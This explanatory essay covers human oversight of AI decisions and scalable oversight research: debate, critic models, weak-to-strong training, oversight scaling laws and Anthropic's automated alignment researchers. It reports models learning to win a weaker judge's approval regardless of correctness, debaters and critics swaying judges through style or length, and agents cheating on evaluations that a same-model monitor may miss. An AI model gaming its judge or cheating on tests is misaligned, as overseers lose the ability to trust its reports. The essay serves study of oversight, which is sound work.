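*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult while it runs. It uses the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements by how often the person's answer can change the range of possible results.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | In the bursary example |
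|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the result through or stop it | The officer accepts or blocks the model's decision |
| Endpoint action | Make one real choice at the end | The officer picks a winner from the model's shortlist |
| Involved interaction | Make several choices that affect what happens next | The model asks the officer about the applicant's family, work and health, and adjusts its assessment after each answer |

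Chiodo and colleagues think current law focuses too much on the final step, and they recommend involved interaction where possible. Involved interaction breaks one large opaque calculation into several smaller ones, separated by questions and answers that anybody can read. But they argue that this creates an unavoidable trade-off. If the officer makes one choice at the end, it is fairly easy to say what she contributed, though nobody may be able to explain how the model made its shortlist. If she answers 20 questions, the record explains much more about the result, but it is harder to tell which answer or intermediate calculation caused a mistake.

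The college could try to find out by changing one answer at a time and rerunning the model. This would work for a fixed questionnaire, even if two answers matter only in combination. It works less well if the model chooses each question based on the last answer. With 20 yes-or-no questions, changing the third answer might then lead to 17 questions the officer never saw, and there are over a million possible paths. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on the design. A college can keep the questions fixed and save a copy of the model with each decision.

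Tracing the cause also doesn't settle who is to blame. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and was the only one to face criminal charges. She deserved some of the blame, but the company had expected her to sit with her hands near the wheel, ready to take over at any moment, while the car drove itself.

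When nobody can identify the cause, the paper suggests learning from British asbestos claims. Some workers who had breathed in asbestos at several employers later developed mesothelioma, a cancer, and couldn't show which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords ruled that each employer should pay according to its share of the exposure. Parliament overturned this for mesothelioma within months, letting a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible employers, which could then recover part of it from the others. Parliament's version seems the better one to copy, because a student who has lost a bursary shouldn't have to work out whether the college or its software supplier made the mistake.

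### Why a named person is still needed

Green's criticism applies best to someone who checks every decision before it takes effect. Someone who hears complaints has an easier job, because the people complaining have already picked out many of the errors and often bring new evidence.

Suppose the college's model refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. If 40 per cent of the wrongly refused students complain and 2 per cent of the correctly refused students do, the college gets 200 justified complaints and 190 unjustified ones. The reviewer upholds 60 per cent of the justified complaints and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the unjustified ones, so she corrects 120 errors and makes 19 new ones. If she checked all 10,000 refusals with the same accuracy, she would correct 300 errors but make 950 new ones.

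The advantage depends on students having some idea of whether the refusal was wrong, so they need to know the reasons and see the data. If they complained at random, 95 per cent of the complaints would be unjustified, and the reviewer would again do more harm than good by this count. In the example, 380 wrongly refused students are still without a bursary, and most of them never complained, so the college also has to search for similar cases. If 30 of the 120 successful complaints involved outdated income figures, it should check the income figures of everyone it refused.

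A person also has to listen to the student, tell her what the college will do and make sure it happens, because a computer can't be held to a promise. The named person should therefore have power over the system as well as the single case, such as the head of student finance rather than the junior officer who clicked "approve".

### How to divide the duties

In 2020, the education secretary cancelled the exams, Ofqual designed the model, teachers ranked the pupils and exam boards issued the grades. Taylor wrote afterwards that the blame lay with "us collectively". That may well be fair, but a pupil with the wrong grade needed to know whom to ask. Under the following division of responsibility, she would start with the institution that used the system on her.

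| | Before the system is in use | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Tests the system on the kinds of people it will affect and reports where it fails | Helps to find the fault and warns other customers |
| Deploying institution | Shows that the system and its reviewers are good enough, and gives reviewers time and authority | Hears the complaint, provides the remedy and looks for similar cases |
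| Reviewer | Learns the system's known weaknesses | Gives an honest account of what she checked and why she agreed |
| Regulator | Sets the standard and examines the evidence | Orders a correction or stops the system if the institution won't |

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to an image from a shop's security camera. Green calls it the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

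The detective failed as a reviewer, since the match was clearly wrong and the police should have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, officers who arrested people based on a match alone would usually arrest the wrong person. The department knew this and still let its officers use the matches, so its leaders bear most of the responsibility.

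The designers had a duty to test the software on people like those it would be used on. Researchers had already found that such software was less accurate on Black faces, and Detroit has a larger share of Black residents than any other big American city. A regulator could have required proof of accuracy before the police used the system, or banned this use. Green favours a ban and thinks no reviewer, however careful, could have made the system acceptable.

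Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024 for $300,000. The police also agreed not to arrest people based on facial recognition results alone, and to review the cases since 2017 in which they had used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

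## What can overseers do when they cannot judge the answer themselves?

Detroit's police could have discovered their mistake with ordinary detective work. An overseer has a harder job when an AI system gives an answer that nobody on her staff could have worked out and that experts may need months to confirm. Her options then depend mostly on whether the answer is easier to check than to find.

### Answers that a computer can check

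Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anyone can confirm within a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. An overseer can accept this answer without understanding or trusting the system that found it.

AI systems can produce mathematical proofs faster than experts can review them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written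 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Overseers don't have to check every step of a proof themselves if it is written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in tiny steps. A computer confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The proof may come from an opaque system, but the part of Lean that checks it is a fairly small program that people wrote and can read. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in the AI's collection have a formal version of this kind.

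The rest depend on human readers, and OpenAI says some may contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others.

Human reviewers are not reliable enough to check a model's proofs by the thousand. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If referees accept all the correct proofs and only 2 per cent of the wrong ones, 74 of the 374 accepted proofs are wrong, or about one in five.

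A Lean check nearly eliminates this problem, but it only shows that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 in that system. A formal statement with a subtraction may therefore differ from the manuscript's, and Lean will still accept a valid proof of it. After OpenAI released ten proofs in August, Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* listed the translation into code among the things experts still had to validate. Checking the statement is usually easier than checking the proof, because a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands, but the reader also has to check the definitions the statement uses.

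### Answers without a cheap check

Few decisions that organisations hand to AI resemble proofs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like.

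Overseers have trouble with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong. One example is deciding what laboratory tests imply about how an AI system will behave in situations too dangerous to try. A milder example is marking essays when the markers share a bias.

Scalable oversight methods help overseers judge work they could not produce or check unaided. These methods are hard to test, because if nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether the method worked. Researchers therefore use questions that they can answer but their participants mostly can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people could consult an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. Most human–AI pairs in experiments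 don't outperform both the human and the AI working alone.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, works like this:

1. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to the same question.
2. Over several rounds, each gives its arguments and attacks the other's.
3. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks a winner.
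4. If the aim is training, the winner gets a reward, so that over time the model learns to argue in ways that win.

Debate relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Later experiments without hidden information gave more mixed results.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about little-known science, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and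 accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

This is encouraging, but guessing would give 50 per cent. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged the debates, too few to show that they ended up better than guessing. They also started lower than the comparison group, so they had more room to improve. Combining group members' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

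When weaker models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. This inconsistency is a serious limitation for training, which can require far more verdicts than people could provide.

Debate also fails if judges respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had changed how one side argued, for example by adding jargon or length, but not the facts of the story. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only changes that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random change of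 style would probably matter less. But a model rewarded for winning debates also has an incentive to find changes that sway the judge.

### A critic for the reviewer

A simpler method adds a second model, the critic, to look for faults. The first model writes an answer, the critic gives a verdict on it with reasons, and a reviewer reads both and decides. This assumes that a fault is easier to confirm than to find. Suppose a reviewer has to approve a 2,000-line program, and the critic reports that it crashes when a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. She can check this by entering "O'Brien". This fits the earlier finding that explanations seem to help most when people can verify them.

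Earlier studies found that such critics helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker models instead of people as judges, on programming problems and visual puzzles. They compared using a critic with having the stronger model only defend its own answer. In three of five pairs of models, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with a critic, and rejected right answers about as often. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

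The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an organisation could use old cases to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and how much less the judge checks when it has a critique.

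A critic may be more valuable while a model is still learning. A stronger model rewarded for a weaker model's approval gradually learns to write answers that win approval whether or not they are right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports this effect on maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, while the weaker model's approval kept rising.

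When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The gain is small, but the steadiness matters more because, on a task without known answers, nobody could see accuracy peak and know when to stop training.

The critic can persuade the judge with bad criticism. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it leaves less room to explain a complicated fault.

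### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels a large set of examples, and engineers train a stronger model on those labels. They then test the stronger model on examples with known answers to see whether it does better than its supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced the method, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) summarises their result as encouraging because the stronger model often outperformed its supervisor.

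The stronger model can surpass its supervisor because the supervisor's random mistakes cancel out in training, like the random differences between teachers in the essay example. If a supervisor sorts programs into safe and unsafe, gets 80 per cent right and errs at random, the stronger model may get well over 80 per cent right. But if the supervisor's mistakes come from calling every long program unsafe, the stronger model can easily learn that rule and repeat the mistakes.

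The method therefore assumes that the stronger model already has most of the relevant knowledge and that the supervisor's errors are hard to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) notes that Burns and colleagues discussed the danger of easily learned errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the stronger model often did worse than its weak supervisors when the data changed. As one remedy, *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes predicting which of the supervisor's labels are correct and training only on those, but somebody then has to check the predictions.

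Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something close to this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable commercial model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on an automated test of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 did more than label examples, and the two models were almost equally capable, so the result is little evidence of how well a supervisor would do if it were much less capable than the model it supervises.

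### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how larger gaps in ability affect oversight. They used four games in which a weaker language model, the overseer, tries to stop a stronger one from achieving its goal. They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11.

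They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, until the chain covered a gap of 400 points. With the best number of steps, oversight would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 per cent in the other three games. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

A chain like this is fragile because every step has to work. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a chain of ten succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. Shortening the steps makes each one less likely to fail, but the chain then needs more of them.

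The games are simple, and the researchers used ratings from a public chatbot ranking to represent general ability, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they show how much the results depend on the task. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, which is what an overseer would want.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems can also do research on how to make other AI systems behave as people intend, which is known as alignment research. Chen and colleagues' main experiment, published in August 2026, gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten failures in smaller models:

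- agreeing with a user's false belief
- obeying disguised harmful requests
- following instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- gaming a measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. The agents could read each other's results before trying again.

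A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 27 per cent. This made it harder to score well by fixing only one form of the problem.

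The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents hadn't known about.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

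According to the paper, this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods all truly closed 20 per cent of the gap, and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best would appear to close about 25 per cent. The result is still good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in computing against the $150 an hour Anthropic paid the researchers.

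### Who checks the checkers

Nobody could have read all 1,601 methods closely, so Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to check them as well. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent, and none of the 39 was among the methods that the paper reported. But the agents and their monitor were the same model, so both are likely to miss any kind of cheating that it doesn't recognise, and the true figure may be higher.

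Bowkis and colleagues worry more about honest mistakes than about cheating. They argue that a company could hand more and more alignment research to AI agents and get a convincing but badly wrong assessment of its next model, even if no agent meant to mislead anyone. One reason is that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice.

Another reason is that the errors may be connected. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten would be wrong if a shared assumption were false, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to judge how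 the answers depend on each other. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here the company might discover it only after releasing a dangerous model.

Human research has errors and shared assumptions too, as the paper acknowledges. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing tests so that tests, rather than open-ended judgement, could decide what worked. Their results therefore don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument concerns questions that have no such test.

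### Whether assistance preserves control

Optimists argue that people have always controlled things they couldn't check unaided. A company director relies on auditors and engineers, but stays in charge by questioning them, comparing their advice and replacing them if necessary. AI assistants could play the same role for overseers, and early experiments, such as those by Bowman and colleagues, suggest that even an unreliable assistant can help.

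A sceptic could reply that an overseer who can't tell good criticism from bad has only moved her trust from one opaque system to another. She would still sign off on the decision, but the critic would in effect be making it.

Both views are right about some cases. The reviewer who types in "O'Brien" keeps control because she confirms the decisive point herself. A mathematician who uses Lean trusts another program, but one that people can read. Someone who accepts an AI monitor's verdict on 1,601 methods is mostly trusting the monitor. Looking inside the model helps only partly so far, but she can still find out how much of that trust is justified.

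Overseers can take a majority vote among several judges, which helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 89.55 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested this with small language models. Its best panel of three reached 89.61 per cent, 0.06 points above its best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Mixing models may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while panels of seven copies of one model didn't improve. People, formal proof checkers and models from other companies are more likely to make different mistakes.

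**Known-answer tests.** An overseer can estimate how often she misses faults by mixing in work whose faults she already knows. If she and her critic accept 3 of 60 faulty reports, their miss rate is about 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research too recent for the model to have learned from. They also warn that AI systems make mistakes no person would, so some of the planted faults should come from AI systems. Even then, people know the answers only to questions they have solved, and the miss rate may be much higher on harder ones.

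Overseers can use evaluators from outside the developer, who can choose tests it hasn't prepared for and have less reason to want a good result. But these evaluators need access. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and that the group had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results. International Business Times reports that OpenAI published estimates of the computing but not the prompts or the model's name. Business Standard calls the group independent but also says that OpenAI formed it, so its independence deserves some scrutiny.

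The group hasn't endorsed the proofs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group described their publication as the start of a process in which people still need time to understand the work. Mathematicians can take that time because an unchecked theorem does little harm while nobody relies on it. Similarly, an overseer who can't judge an answer can often refuse to act on it until somebody finds a way to check it.
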